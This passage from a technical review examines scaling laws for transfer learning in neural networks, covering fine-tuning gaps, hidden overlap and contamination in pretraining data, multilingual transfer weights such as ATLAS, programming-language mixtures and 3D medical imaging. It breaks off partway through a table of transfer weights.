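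Very small datasets may not follow the same curve as larger ones. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, describes a "rectified" law in which performance improves slowly with the first fine-tuning data and follows a power law only once the dataset is larger. If some of Barnett's runs fell in the slow phase, the fitted exponents and floors would be inaccurate.

The gap also does not reliably indicate how familiar the target is. The Pile included the Enron emails, yet their estimated gap is larger than that of the mathematics papers, which appeared after the Pile was compiled. Barnett suggests that larger models may have smaller gaps, which would help explain why pretraining works so well at scale, but he describes this as speculation, and his experiment could not test it because it used only one model size.

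### From simulations to laboratory measurements

The same law has a practical use in materials science because simulating a material is much cheaper than making and measuring it. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, pretrained small neural networks on simulated properties of about 70,000 polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. They then fine-tuned the networks on laboratory measurements, with 607 for density but only 39 for thermal conductivity.

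More simulations reduced the error for all four properties tested, but for thermal conductivity the improvement stopped at about 10,000 simulations. The estimated gap for the refractive index was practically zero, but this is of little use to a developer because the error falls so slowly. With an exponent of only 0.0145, ten times as many simulations would cut the error by about 3 percent, and halving it would take nearly $10^{21}$ times as many.

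The results for density show how much an estimated gap can depend on the fit. When Minami and colleagues varied only the number of simulations, the fitted error fell towards zero. When they also varied the number of laboratory measurements, the fit had both a positive gap and an error floor of 0.0535 that would remain however much data they added. They calculated from this second fit that, at the current size of the datasets, one more laboratory measurement would reduce the error as much as 221 more simulations.

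In another experiment, Minami and colleagues pretrained on the measured thermal conductivity of inorganic compounds and fine-tuned on electrical conductivity. In metals, free electrons carry both heat and electricity, and a physical law relates the two conductivities. Extra thermal data kept improving predictions for materials that obey this law but did not help with those that deviate from it. This difference was not visible in the average over all materials, which levelled off at about 4,000 compounds while predictions for some groups were still improving.

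Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, extended the polymer experiments to every combination of 43 simulated and 61 measured properties. Transfer improved significantly for some pairs as the database grew, but not for others. Like Minami and colleagues, they studied the effect of more source data, so their results don't show whether larger networks transfer more.

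### Does the effect of model size recur?

Larger models generally do better after fine-tuning, but this does not establish that they transfer more, since larger models also tend to do better without any transfer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, illustrate the problem. They fine-tuned language models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, and fitted this law:

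$$L(X, D_f) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

$D_f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $X$ is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining data. They measured error by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. When fine-tuning adjusted all the parameters, the exponents were as follows:

| Target task | Model size | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
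| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Summarization in several languages | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 |

By these figures, doubling the model's size reduces the error as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 5 to 11, depending on the task. In the text-to-Python law, doubling the model's size increases the effective data transferred as much as multiplying the Python data by 4.3. Zhang and colleagues had no models trained from scratch to compare with, so the two figures are not equivalent. They note that they studied what affects fine-tuning, not transfer itself. Their law's predictions for the 16-billion-parameter models were also sometimes poor, especially for Chinese. They attribute this to having only four smaller sizes to fit the law to and to unstable pretraining of the largest Chinese model.

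Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning benefits more from a larger model than from more pretraining data. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the opposite order for image tasks, with pretraining data mattering most, then model size, then fine-tuning data. This may be due to the difference between images and text, or to how Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining data. They used snapshots from partway through a single run, which they acknowledge is not ideal. Their snapshots, like Barnett's, were taken before the learning-rate schedule had finished, which can distort the estimated value of data, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues.

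In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) report the clearest contrast to an effect that grows with model size. They pretrained models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text, then switched them to more specialized text. They compared the loss after the switch with what it would have been if training had continued on web text. The switch changed the loss by nearly the same amount at all three sizes, and they hypothesize that this change does not depend on model size.

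If that is right, spillover grows in absolute terms with model size, because larger models trained only on web text have lower loss on the specialized text. But the gap in loss between them and models that switched to the specialized text stays the same, and the compute slowdown would increase, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. However, the largest of these models is only sixteen times the size of the smallest, and Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for models of commonly used sizes.

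Kim's runs remain the closest match to the original experiment because they vary model size and include models trained from scratch. They support the finding that larger models gain more from pretraining, but only up to 124 million parameters. *Breaking Language Barriers* makes the same kind of comparison at up to 5 billion parameters, and its combined term for data and size is further evidence that the benefit of pretraining depends on model size.

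## Telling real transfer from hidden overlap in the training data

All the experiments so far rely on knowing what was in a model's pretraining data, and with web text researchers often don't. OpenAI's GPT-2 is an early example. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, removed non-English pages from its web training data and were surprised that the model could still translate some French. Given a few example translations in the prompt, the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English and 5 from English into French. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human one. The English-to-French score is slightly worse than that of word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list.

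A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, or one part in 4,000. Some French phrases appeared in English sentences right next to their translations, as when a speaker remarks that "perfume" sounds better in French as "parfum". If nobody had searched the data, the model's ability in French would have looked like spillover from English.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found non-English text in all six of the English collections they examined. It made up only 0.78 percent of the training data for RoBERTa and 0.22 percent for T5, two widely used language models. But the collections are so large that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. T5's data contained non-English text even though its developers had used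 a classifier to remove it.

The more text in a language RoBERTa was trained on, the better it performed in that language. The rank correlation was about 0.68 for predicting missing words and 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying parts of speech. A language's similarity to English predicted performance less well, with correlations of about 0.3. These correlations don't prove that the traces of other languages in the training data caused the performance. Retraining the models on text verified to be English would test this directly. Blevins and Zettlemoyer left that to others and considered it nearly impossible to control the language of so much text.

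### How overlap can imitate growth with model size

Overlap might seem harmless in a study of model size if every model trains on the same data. But larger models may make better use of the same traces. A simple linear model, which none of the papers cited here uses, shows the problem:

$$D_{\text{eff}}(N) = T(N) + m(N) \cdot h$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the amount of target data that a model of size $N$ behaves as if it had trained on, and $h$ is the amount of target data hidden in the source. The multiplier $m$ is how much each unit of hidden data adds to $D_{\text{eff}}$ at that model size, and $T$ is what the source would add without any overlap. If $m$ rises with model size, so does $D_{\text{eff}}$, even if $T$ is zero at every size. A plot of performance against size would therefore look like growing transfer whether the growth came from $m$ or from $T$.

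There is direct evidence that larger models gain more from some leaks of test data. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) planted translation test questions and their answers in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On average, this inflated the larger model's scores 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's.

Leaked test data can also exaggerate a real trend. Earlier studies had found that the word-by-word predictions of larger models match human reading times less well. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) checked whether this was because the models had already seen the test passages. Models trained on data without those passages still showed the trend on all five sets of reading times. Deliberately training models on the passages made the trend look stronger than it was, because the larger models learned more from the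 same number of updates.

### Dated cut-offs and invented data

The simplest precaution is to test on text published after the training data was collected. The mathematics papers and statistics textbook in Barnett's study met this condition. The model can't have read such text in training, but it may have read a lot of similar text. A new mathematics paper shares its notation and most of its vocabulary with older papers, which may be why the mathematics papers had the smallest transfer gap of Barnett's five targets.

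A test released after a model's training cut-off can still contain text the model was trained on. CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, came out after the cut-off for GPT-2's data, so none of its questions or answers could have leaked. However, about 15 percent of its news passages were already in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Radford and colleagues measured overlap by searching for shared sequences of eight words, which finds copied text but can miss paraphrases. A cut-off is more informative when it excludes whole subjects. One model was trained only on text from before 1931 for this reason, though some later text leaked into its data.

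Invented data is a stronger safeguard against overlap, because training data can't contain facts that nobody had yet made up. For his fictional encyclopedia, Barnett had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write biographies of imaginary people. A model tested on these biographies can't recall their content, but it has trained on many real biographies, so the form is familiar. GPT-3.5 also learned to write from existing text, so the biographies may resemble that text more than data from a new domain would. And researchers can't use invented data to test whether a model has learned a real subject, such as chemistry.

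### Filtering out the overlap

Researchers can also try to remove the overlapping data and see whether the ability disappears. If it survives a perfect filter, overlap was not the cause. In practice filters miss some data, and a model can sometimes learn from a small amount. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple English stories and filtered out a Spanish version of the same stories. They controlled how much Spanish the filter missed, and even a little made the models' loss on Spanish fall quickly. In their main experiment, a filter that removed 99 percent of the Spanish would still have left about 7 million tokens. Rathi and Radford likewise found that small increases in labelling errors made their medical filter much less effective. They suggest that sufficiently large models might learn from the few samples a filter misses, although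 in their own runs filtering became more effective as models grew.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) used filtering to explain why PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, could translate even though nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. It found that 1.4 percent of PaLM's training passages mixed English with another language and 0.34 percent contained at least one sentence with its translation. PaLM had seen more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in 44 languages. Languages with more passages also tended to have more translations (a correlation of 0.94). We therefore can't tell from a correlation like the one for RoBERTa whether a model benefits from foreign text in general or from the translations that come with it.

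Briakou and colleagues measured the effect of the translations by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's data. In some runs they replaced the passages containing translations with other bilingual text. Models of both sizes trained on about 105 billion tokens, so the comparison isolates model size. The table gives their BLEU scores for translation into English, with the percentage lost in brackets.

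| Languages and prompt | 1B, all data | 1B, translations removed | 8B, all data | 8B, translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four high-resource languages, no examples | 12.5 | 5.1 (−59%) | 24.0 | 22.2 (−8%) |
| Four high-resource languages, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 (−40%) | 30.4 | 27.4 (−10%) |
| All 44 languages, no examples | 2.1 | 0.8 (−62%) | 7.2 | 5.9 (−18%) |
| All 44 languages, five examples | 3.3 | 1.6 (−52%) | 12.4 | 10.5 (−15%) |

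Briakou and colleagues conclude that the effect of accidental translations diminishes with model size. In percentage terms, it shrank in every comparison. In BLEU points, it shrank for the four languages with the most data (French, German, Spanish and Italian) but not for the average of all 44. Without examples, that average fell by 1.3 points at both model sizes. With five examples, it fell by 1.7 points for the small model and 1.9 for the large one. The small model could hardly translate most of the 44 languages, so its scores had little room to fall.

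The planted test questions helped the larger model more, but that need not conflict with these results, because the two experiments concern different kinds of overlap. Larger models are better at memorizing test answers they have seen in training. Accidental translations are mostly examples of how to translate, and a larger model may need fewer of them because it can work out more from ordinary text in each language. Overlap can therefore bias a trend with model size in either direction, depending on the kind of overlap.

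In the strictest version of the experiment, Briakou and colleagues removed all the non-English text they could detect. Without examples in the prompt, the small model then scored 1.1 on the four high-resource languages, but the large one scored 17.3, about 70 percent of its score with all the data. (With five examples the reported score is 25.9, but the paper gives identical figures for this condition and a milder one in every language group, which suggests a copying error.)

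A rise from 1.1 to 17.3 could mean that transfer from English grew with model size, or that the larger model made better use of foreign text that the filter had missed. Briakou and colleagues mention both explanations. The ability was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet, which is consistent with either one, because these languages share more words with English but are presumably also easier for a detector to mistake for English.

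Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, separated kinds of overlap more finely. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language. Removing the roughly 2 percent of documents that mixed the two languages cut the average translation score from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised the score to 20.2, while restoring only those that switched between languages without translating raised it to 12.4.

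Part of the drop came from models not answering in the requested language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained on filtered data wrote German 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the unfiltered one. Translation quality also fell: among the answers in German, the filtered model scored 7.7 and the unfiltered one 17.4.

Removing the mixed documents did less harm to other abilities that span two languages. On a test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in another, the score fell only from 30.4 to 27.5, and on a similar test it rose slightly. This is good evidence that some transfer between languages doesn't depend on mixed documents. Shao and colleagues also report stable scores on reasoning tests, but some of these are weak evidence. On a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, models scored between 48 and 55 percent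 with or without the mixed documents, about what guessing would achieve. Shao and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their results don't show how any of this changes with scale.

### Adding a known dose

Even without a clean dataset, researchers can also add a known amount of target data and measure how much it helps. Hernandez and colleagues did this to check whether stray Python in their English text explained their models' performance on Python before fine-tuning. Their larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on 72 million characters of Python, equal to 0.3 percent of the text.

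Hernandez and colleagues then pretrained models on text with 0.3 percent Python mixed in. If the original effect had come from hidden Python, the text would already have contained 0.3 percent, and the addition would have doubled the effective amount to 0.6 percent. Instead, the effective amount rose 4.5-fold, to 1.35 percent. They concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from text.

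The result rules out the simplest version of the hidden-Python explanation, in which each hidden character counts once. The linear model introduced above, which is not part of their analysis, shows that another version remains possible. With all amounts as percentages of the text, the two measurements are

$$T + m h = 0.30, \qquad T + m(h + 0.30) = 1.35$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $0.30m = 1.05$, so $m = 3.5$. Each added character of Python was worth 3.5 characters to a model trained from scratch, presumably because the model had also learned from English. If hidden characters were worth as much as added ones, then $h$ can be at most $0.30/3.5$, or about 0.09 percent. That is 21 million characters, and it would account for the entire original score. Each row of this table fits both measurements:

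| Hidden Python | Its value at face value | Extra value from amplification by text | Supplied by text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.03% (7 million characters) | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.195 |
| 0.06% (14 million) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.086% (21 million) | 0.086 | 0.214 | 0 |

Even in the last row, English accounts for about 70 percent of the effect, because it makes each character of Python more useful. In that sense, the conclusion of Hernandez and colleagues holds. But the test doesn't show that a model would learn any Python from text that contains none, as spillover from a true specialist would require.

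The calculation assumes that every character of Python helps equally. If the benefit grew with the square root of the amount, just 0.016 percent hidden Python, or fewer than 4 million characters, could explain both measurements. But *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in how much models learn from one part of a mixture as its share of the data or the size of the model changes. If Python has such a threshold and the hidden amount was below it, that Python would have contributed almost nothing, and the original score would be due to text.

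Hidden Python in the pretraining data could also affect the transfer law. If it came to 21 million characters, it would be about 70 times the 300,000 characters in the fine-tuning example. That amount would stay the same however much Python the model was later fine-tuned on, so it could make the benefit of pretraining depend less on the amount of fine-tuning data. This would lower the exponent $\alpha$, which Hernandez and colleagues interpret as a measure of how close the two domains are.

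Testing several amounts of overlapping data would reveal more than testing one. Shilov and colleagues trained models on all their English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens. The curve converts any loss on Spanish into an equivalent number of Spanish training tokens. They used it to test a method that confines what a model learns about Spanish to a small set of parameters, which they then delete. One model trained this way had seen 144 million Spanish tokens not labelled as Spanish, but after the deletion its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens.

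Repeating the Python test with several doses at several model sizes would help separate the two explanations for growth. The doses would give an estimate of $m$ at each size, while $h$ would be the same for every model. Hidden Python could explain growth in effective Python up to the rate at which $m$ grew, and any growth beyond that would have to come from text alone. Hernandez and colleagues report one dose and one multiplier for their larger models, so their test can't separate the two explanations. Shilov and colleagues varied model size, but only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

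### Tracing influential documents

Researchers can also trace a model's output back to the training documents that influenced it. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. If GPT-2's translations depended mainly on pages containing French, the model probably learned to translate from those pages, whereas strong influence from purely English pages would suggest transfer. This method can expose overlap that a filter would miss. Rathi and Radford, citing earlier work with the method, note that influence can vary a lot between tokens in the same document, and that some data improve an ability without containing knowledge of the subject. But influence scores are estimates, and low scores for individual French pages would not rule out a large combined effect from thousands of them.

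### Overlap that belongs to the domains

Some overlap is a normal part of the target data. Python files, for example, contain English in their comments and function names, and a test without that English would no longer measure transfer to Python as people write it. Python code on English web pages is a different kind of overlap, because it is target data in the source, and a better filter could remove it.

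A benefit from reading comments is therefore real transfer, but it doesn't show that English helps a model to program. Measuring the loss separately on comments and executable code would help to distinguish better prediction of comments from better prediction of code. Hernandez and colleagues report only a loss averaged over all tokens, so we don't know how much of their effect comes from English inside the files. Later studies have looked at individual tokens. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical tokens from their medical test articles, and Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss on each token of biology articles to check that a few extreme values were not driving the average.

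For many subjects, there is no clear line between transfer and hidden overlap. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using two filters for biology. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Models trained with the strict filter were worse at predicting biology articles. The additional articles it removed may have contained passages of biology, which would be hidden overlap, or knowledge of medicine and chemistry may help with biology, which would be transfer. A medical article that explains how a virus enters a cell is arguably both. Testing several increasingly strict filters at least shows how much the measured transfer depends on what the filter removes.

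How much the distinction matters depends on the decision. A forecast of what a specialist model trained on real data can do should include the effect of any traces of other domains in that data. A developer who wants the specialist to stay narrow needs to know how much of an ability comes from overlap, because cleaning the data can remove only that part.

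## Experiments that train on several domains at once

In joint training, a model learns the source and target together, from a mixture whose proportions the researchers choose, instead of learning the source first as in the fine-tuning experiments. Developers usually train general language models this way, on web pages, books, code and many languages at once.

Researchers measure transfer in a joint training run by comparing the joint model's loss on the target domain with that of a model trained without the source domain. The result depends on whether the two models train on the same amount of target data or the same amount of data in total. Suppose a model trains on 50 billion tokens of Spanish and 50 billion of French, and Spanish is the target. If the French helps at all, this model will beat one trained on the same 50 billion tokens of Spanish alone. It will beat a model trained on 100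 billion tokens of Spanish only if the French lowers the loss more than another 50 billion tokens of Spanish would, which is unlikely unless the Spanish model has run out of new text.

With enough training runs, researchers can fit a transfer weight, which is the amount of target data that one unit of source data can replace. At a weight of 0.2, 100 billion tokens of French improve a model's Spanish as much as 20 billion tokens of Spanish would. A weight of zero means the source data doesn't help, and a negative weight means it makes the model worse on the target.

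### ATLAS and its effective-data formula

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their training text covered more than 400 languages, and they tested the models on 48. Their law keeps the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaces the amount of data with an effective amount:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

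Tokens in the target language, $D_t$, have a weight of 1. The three languages that most often appear alongside the target in the training mixtures each have their own weight $\tau_i$, and all remaining tokens share the weight $\tau_{\text{other}}$. For example, with invented weights of 0.3 for a related language and 0.05 for other languages, a model trained on 10 billion tokens of the target, 20 billion of the related language and 70 billion of the others has an effective 10 + 6 + 3.5 = 19.5 billion tokens.

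The function $S$ discounts repeated text, which matters for languages with little of it. The first pass through a language's $U$ unique tokens counts fully, and later passes count for less and less:

$$S(D) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right] \quad \text{when } D > U$$

No matter how often the text repeats, it counts for at most $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$ tokens. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a billion unique tokens would count for at most three billion.

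### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer between two languages directly, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on an even mixture of source and target. They recorded the first model's loss after $d_{\text{mono}}$ tokens, then found the total number of tokens, $d_{\text{bi}}$, that the bilingual model needed to match it. The transfer score is

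$$\text{score} = -\frac{d_{\text{bi}} - 2d_{\text{mono}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

In the main experiment, the models had 2 billion parameters and $d_{\text{mono}}$ was 42 billion tokens. The last column of this table gives the transfer weight each score would imply if no text repeated. This calculation is not in the paper.

| Tokens the bilingual model needs | Target-language tokens among them | Score | Implied weight of a source token |
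|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The full matrix has scores for 38 by 38 languages, or 1,444 entries, but Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 pairs directly (90 according to an appendix). To estimate the rest, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time, measured how its loss on the others changed, and trained a statistical model to predict the transfer score from those changes. The statistical model explained 85 percent of the variation in scores among measured pairs held out from its training.

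The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the definition above, the bilingual model typically needed about 94 billion tokens for pairs that share a script and 100 billion for the others, so even languages with the same script interfered slightly with each other on average. Some related pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, did help each other. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

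How much one language helped another was a poor predictor of how much it was helped in return. The correlation between the two directions was −0.11 across all pairs, although languages that share both a family and a script tended to have similar scores both ways. The estimates are less reliable for languages with little text, such as Urdu and Pashto, which appear to interfere with every other language. The direct measurements covered only ten languages, all with moderate or large amounts of text.

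### The cost of adding languages

Multilingual models often do worse in each language as developers add more of them, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it with even mixtures of up to 50 languages. For $K$ languages and $D_t$ tokens in each, they fitted

$$L = L_{\infty} + \frac{A K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

with $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. The positive exponent means that the languages compete for the model's limited capacity. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less data of its own when the others are present, which is positive transfer. To go from $K$ languages to $4K$ without a higher loss in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times larger and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. That is 32 percent fewer tokens per language, and about 3.8 times the compute.

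Interference from adding languages raises loss less in larger models, because $N^{\alpha}$ divides the whole capacity term. But fifty languages make that term $50^{0.11}$, or 1.54, times as large as one language does, whether the model has 10 million parameters or 8 billion. By the same fit, a 50-language model at any size needs about two and a half times as many parameters as a single-language model to offset this increase.

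*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) increased the coverage of a 3-billion-parameter model from 25 languages to 400. It attributes the curse of multilinguality mainly to limited model capacity and to the quality and distribution of the multilingual data, so the number of languages may not be the real cause.

### Do transfer weights depend on model size?

The ATLAS formula uses the same weights for models of every size. But in the text-to-Python law, the effective data transferred from a fixed amount of English grows with model size as $N^{0.38}$. If a token's weight grew at that rate, it would rise about 13-fold between the smallest and largest ATLAS models.

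Yet the formula predicted the losses of large models well. Longpre and colleagues fitted it without the 660-million- and 8-billion-parameter models, then used it to predict those models' losses. The $R^2$ was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A version that counted only target-language tokens scored −0.75.

This is weaker evidence for constant weights than it looks. The 660-million-parameter model is in the middle of the range, and the largest model left in the fit had 4.3 billion parameters, so the test extrapolates by only a factor of two. Over that increase in size, a weight growing as $N^{0.38}$ would rise by just 29 percent. A simpler version of the law, with one shared weight for all the other languages, also scored 0.89. Separate weights improved the predictions only for new mixtures of languages, from 0.66 to 0.82. The test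 on large models is good evidence that tokens in other languages contribute, but it could easily miss a gradual change in how much they contribute.

Longpre and colleagues report that measured transfer scores rose modestly in larger models for language pairs that help each other, and moved towards zero for pairs that interfere. Their formula cannot reproduce this because its weights are constant. When the bilingual and monolingual models have the same size, the size term cancels, and the number of tokens the bilingual model needs depends only on the weight (as long as no text repeats), so the score does not change with size. The constant weights are therefore an approximation that predicts loss well, but the paper's measurements suggest that transfer grows somewhat with model size.

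The growth may have been much clearer in the text-to-Python experiment partly because target data was scarcer there. The Python sets were too small for larger models to benefit from their size without also training on English. In the language-pair experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters had 42 billion tokens of the target language, close to the usual twenty per parameter, so there was less of a shortage for the source data to make up for.

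The amount of transfer can grow with model size even under a constant weight, which makes the effective data from transfer proportional to the amount of source data. Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of English constant as models grew. If a developer instead kept the mixture fixed and trained on twenty tokens per parameter, the transferred amount would grow in proportion to $N$, which is faster than $N^{0.38}$, while its share of the effective data stayed the same.

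Finally, a jointly trained model has to keep performing well on both domains, while a fine-tuned one can forget the source domain. Competition for capacity may therefore hide some of the benefit of transfer in small joint models. None of these studies separates the three explanations.

ATLAS also includes a comparison closer to the text-to-Python design. Longpre and colleagues continued training multilingual models on a single language and compared them with models trained on that language from scratch. At 2 billion parameters, the models trained from scratch took 144 to 283 billion tokens to catch up, depending on the language. The compute needed to catch up grew as $N^{1.65}$. Since compute is about $6ND$, the number of tokens grew as $N^{0.65}$, so a model ten times larger needs 4.5 times as many tokens to catch up. That is less than the tenfold increase in data that the usual ratio of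 tokens to parameters would give it, which matches the pattern for Python, where the amount transferred grew but its share shrank. Part of the multilingual models' head start is not transfer, because they had already trained on roughly 14 billion tokens in each of the better-resourced target languages, about 1.4 percent of their trillion training tokens.

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) avoided this kind of overlap in *LiveCLKTBench* by using recent facts. They trained existing models on reports in one language about new films, music releases and sports results, then asked about them in other languages. Larger models transferred more of the facts between languages, though the gains diminished with scale. The models already knew all the languages, so this is evidence about transferring facts rather than learning a new domain.

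### When target data is scarce

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested joint training under conditions closer to those of the Python experiment. In more than 2,000 runs at Apple, they trained models of 101 million to 805 million parameters on a small amount of target data, such as German or mathematics, mixed with unlimited general English text. A model trained on a single source can usually repeat its data about four times before the returns fall off, but in these mixtures 15 to 20 repetitions of the target data could be best, because the steady supply of new English text delayed overfitting.

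Larger models overfitted sooner. When 100 million tokens of German made up 20 percent of the mixture, the larger models' loss eventually rose, while the smallest models' loss levelled off or kept falling. But the larger models reached a lower loss before theirs rose, and the best result came from a larger model at every training budget.

For a German set of 50 million tokens, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5 percent for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 percent for the 539-million-parameter model. Since the models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, both shares amount to about 20 passes through the German set, or about a billion tokens. The amount of English grew from about 9 billion tokens to 53 billion. Nearly all of the larger model's extra training was therefore in English, so transfer could plausibly explain its lower loss in German. The extra parameters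 could also have helped on their own, and separating the two effects would require training models of each size without English.

The law that Sedova and colleagues fitted also has a weight that does not depend on model size, but it lets size and data interact in another way:

$$L = E + \gamma h + C N^{-\beta} + B N^{\delta} D_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = \tau D_T + (1-h)D_{\text{total}}$$

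Here $h$ is the target's share of the mixture, and $D_T$ is the amount of target data, discounted for repetition. English tokens count at full value, and $\tau$ is the value of a target token relative to an English one. ATLAS uses the reverse convention. Because of the factor $N^{\delta}$, a shortage of effective data degrades a larger model more.

This law, when fitted without the largest model, predicted that model's loss with an $R^2$ of 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics. These scores give extra weight to runs with a lot of repetition, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.89 for ATLAS. Still, they leave more room for an effect of model size that the law does not capture, and they come from the regime in which the text-to-Python law showed such an effect.

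### Programming languages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, ran over 1,000 experiments on seven programming languages. (Luo and colleagues have a separate study with a similar title.) To measure transfer, they compared two ways of using 128 billion training tokens. They trained one model twice on the same 64 billion tokens of the target language, and another once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of a second language. This tests whether new code in another language is more useful than repeating the old code.

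For six of the seven languages, every partner was better than repetition. The largest gain came from adding C# to Java, which reduced the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718, or by about 20.5 percent. (The printed table has 0.794 in the place of the Java baseline, but its own percentages are correct only for a baseline of 0.903. It appears to list the Java losses in the wrong columns.)

Python was the exception. Adding Java lowered its loss by 0.010, but adding each of the other five languages raised it by 0.007 to 0.021. Adding Python lowered the loss by 0.054 for Java and 0.030 for JavaScript.

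C# and Java have similar syntax and libraries, so it makes sense that they would help each other, but something unusual in the Java data or test set may have exaggerated the size of Java's gain. In the single-language fits, Java is about as predictable as Rust, but in the mixing experiment the loss on Java stayed above 0.7 with every partner, while the loss on Rust was about 0.4.

Yang and colleagues trained models of several sizes but don't break these results down by size. They do so for another experiment, which used a trillion tokens, mostly Python programs with equivalents in six other languages. It compared shuffling the programs with placing each one next to its translation. This table gives the percentage of programs the models wrote correctly on the first attempt in a standard test.

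| Model size | Java, shuffled | Java, paired | Python, shuffled | Python, paired | Five-language average, shuffled | Five-language average, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.9 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.7 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| 3 billion | 7.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 25.6 | 21.6 | 25.1 |
| 7 billion | 14.6 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 26.2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

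The gain from pairing grew with model size for Java, from 6 percentage points to 18, but at 7 billion parameters Python did 8 points worse with pairing. The average gain rose to 3.5 points and then fell to 1.3. Whether transfer appears to grow with model size in this experiment depends on the language.

Models trained on pairs were also better at translating directly between languages that were never paired with each other in training, such as Java and Go. Every training pair included Python, and Yang and colleagues suggest that Python served as a bridge between the other languages.

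### Medical scans

Transfer weights are not limited to text. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, trained a model to fill in hidden parts of three-dimensional scans. They used six domains that combine a type of scan (CT, MRI or PET) with a part of the body. For a training budget of $T$ scans, of which a share $h_j$ comes from domain $j$, they predict the loss on domain $i$ as

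$$L_i = E_i + \frac{C_i}{\left(\sum_j \tau_{ij} h_j T\right)^{\beta_i}}$$

They estimated each weight $\tau_{ij}$ by training on domain $j$ alone and testing on domain $i$, then used the weights to predict how mixtures would perform. Their breakdown of how much each source contributed implies the following averages.

| Domain | Average weight as a source for the other five | Average weight of the other five as sources for it |
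|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Abdominal MRI | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Brain MRI, T1 type | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Brain MRI, T2 type | 0.26 | 0.21 |
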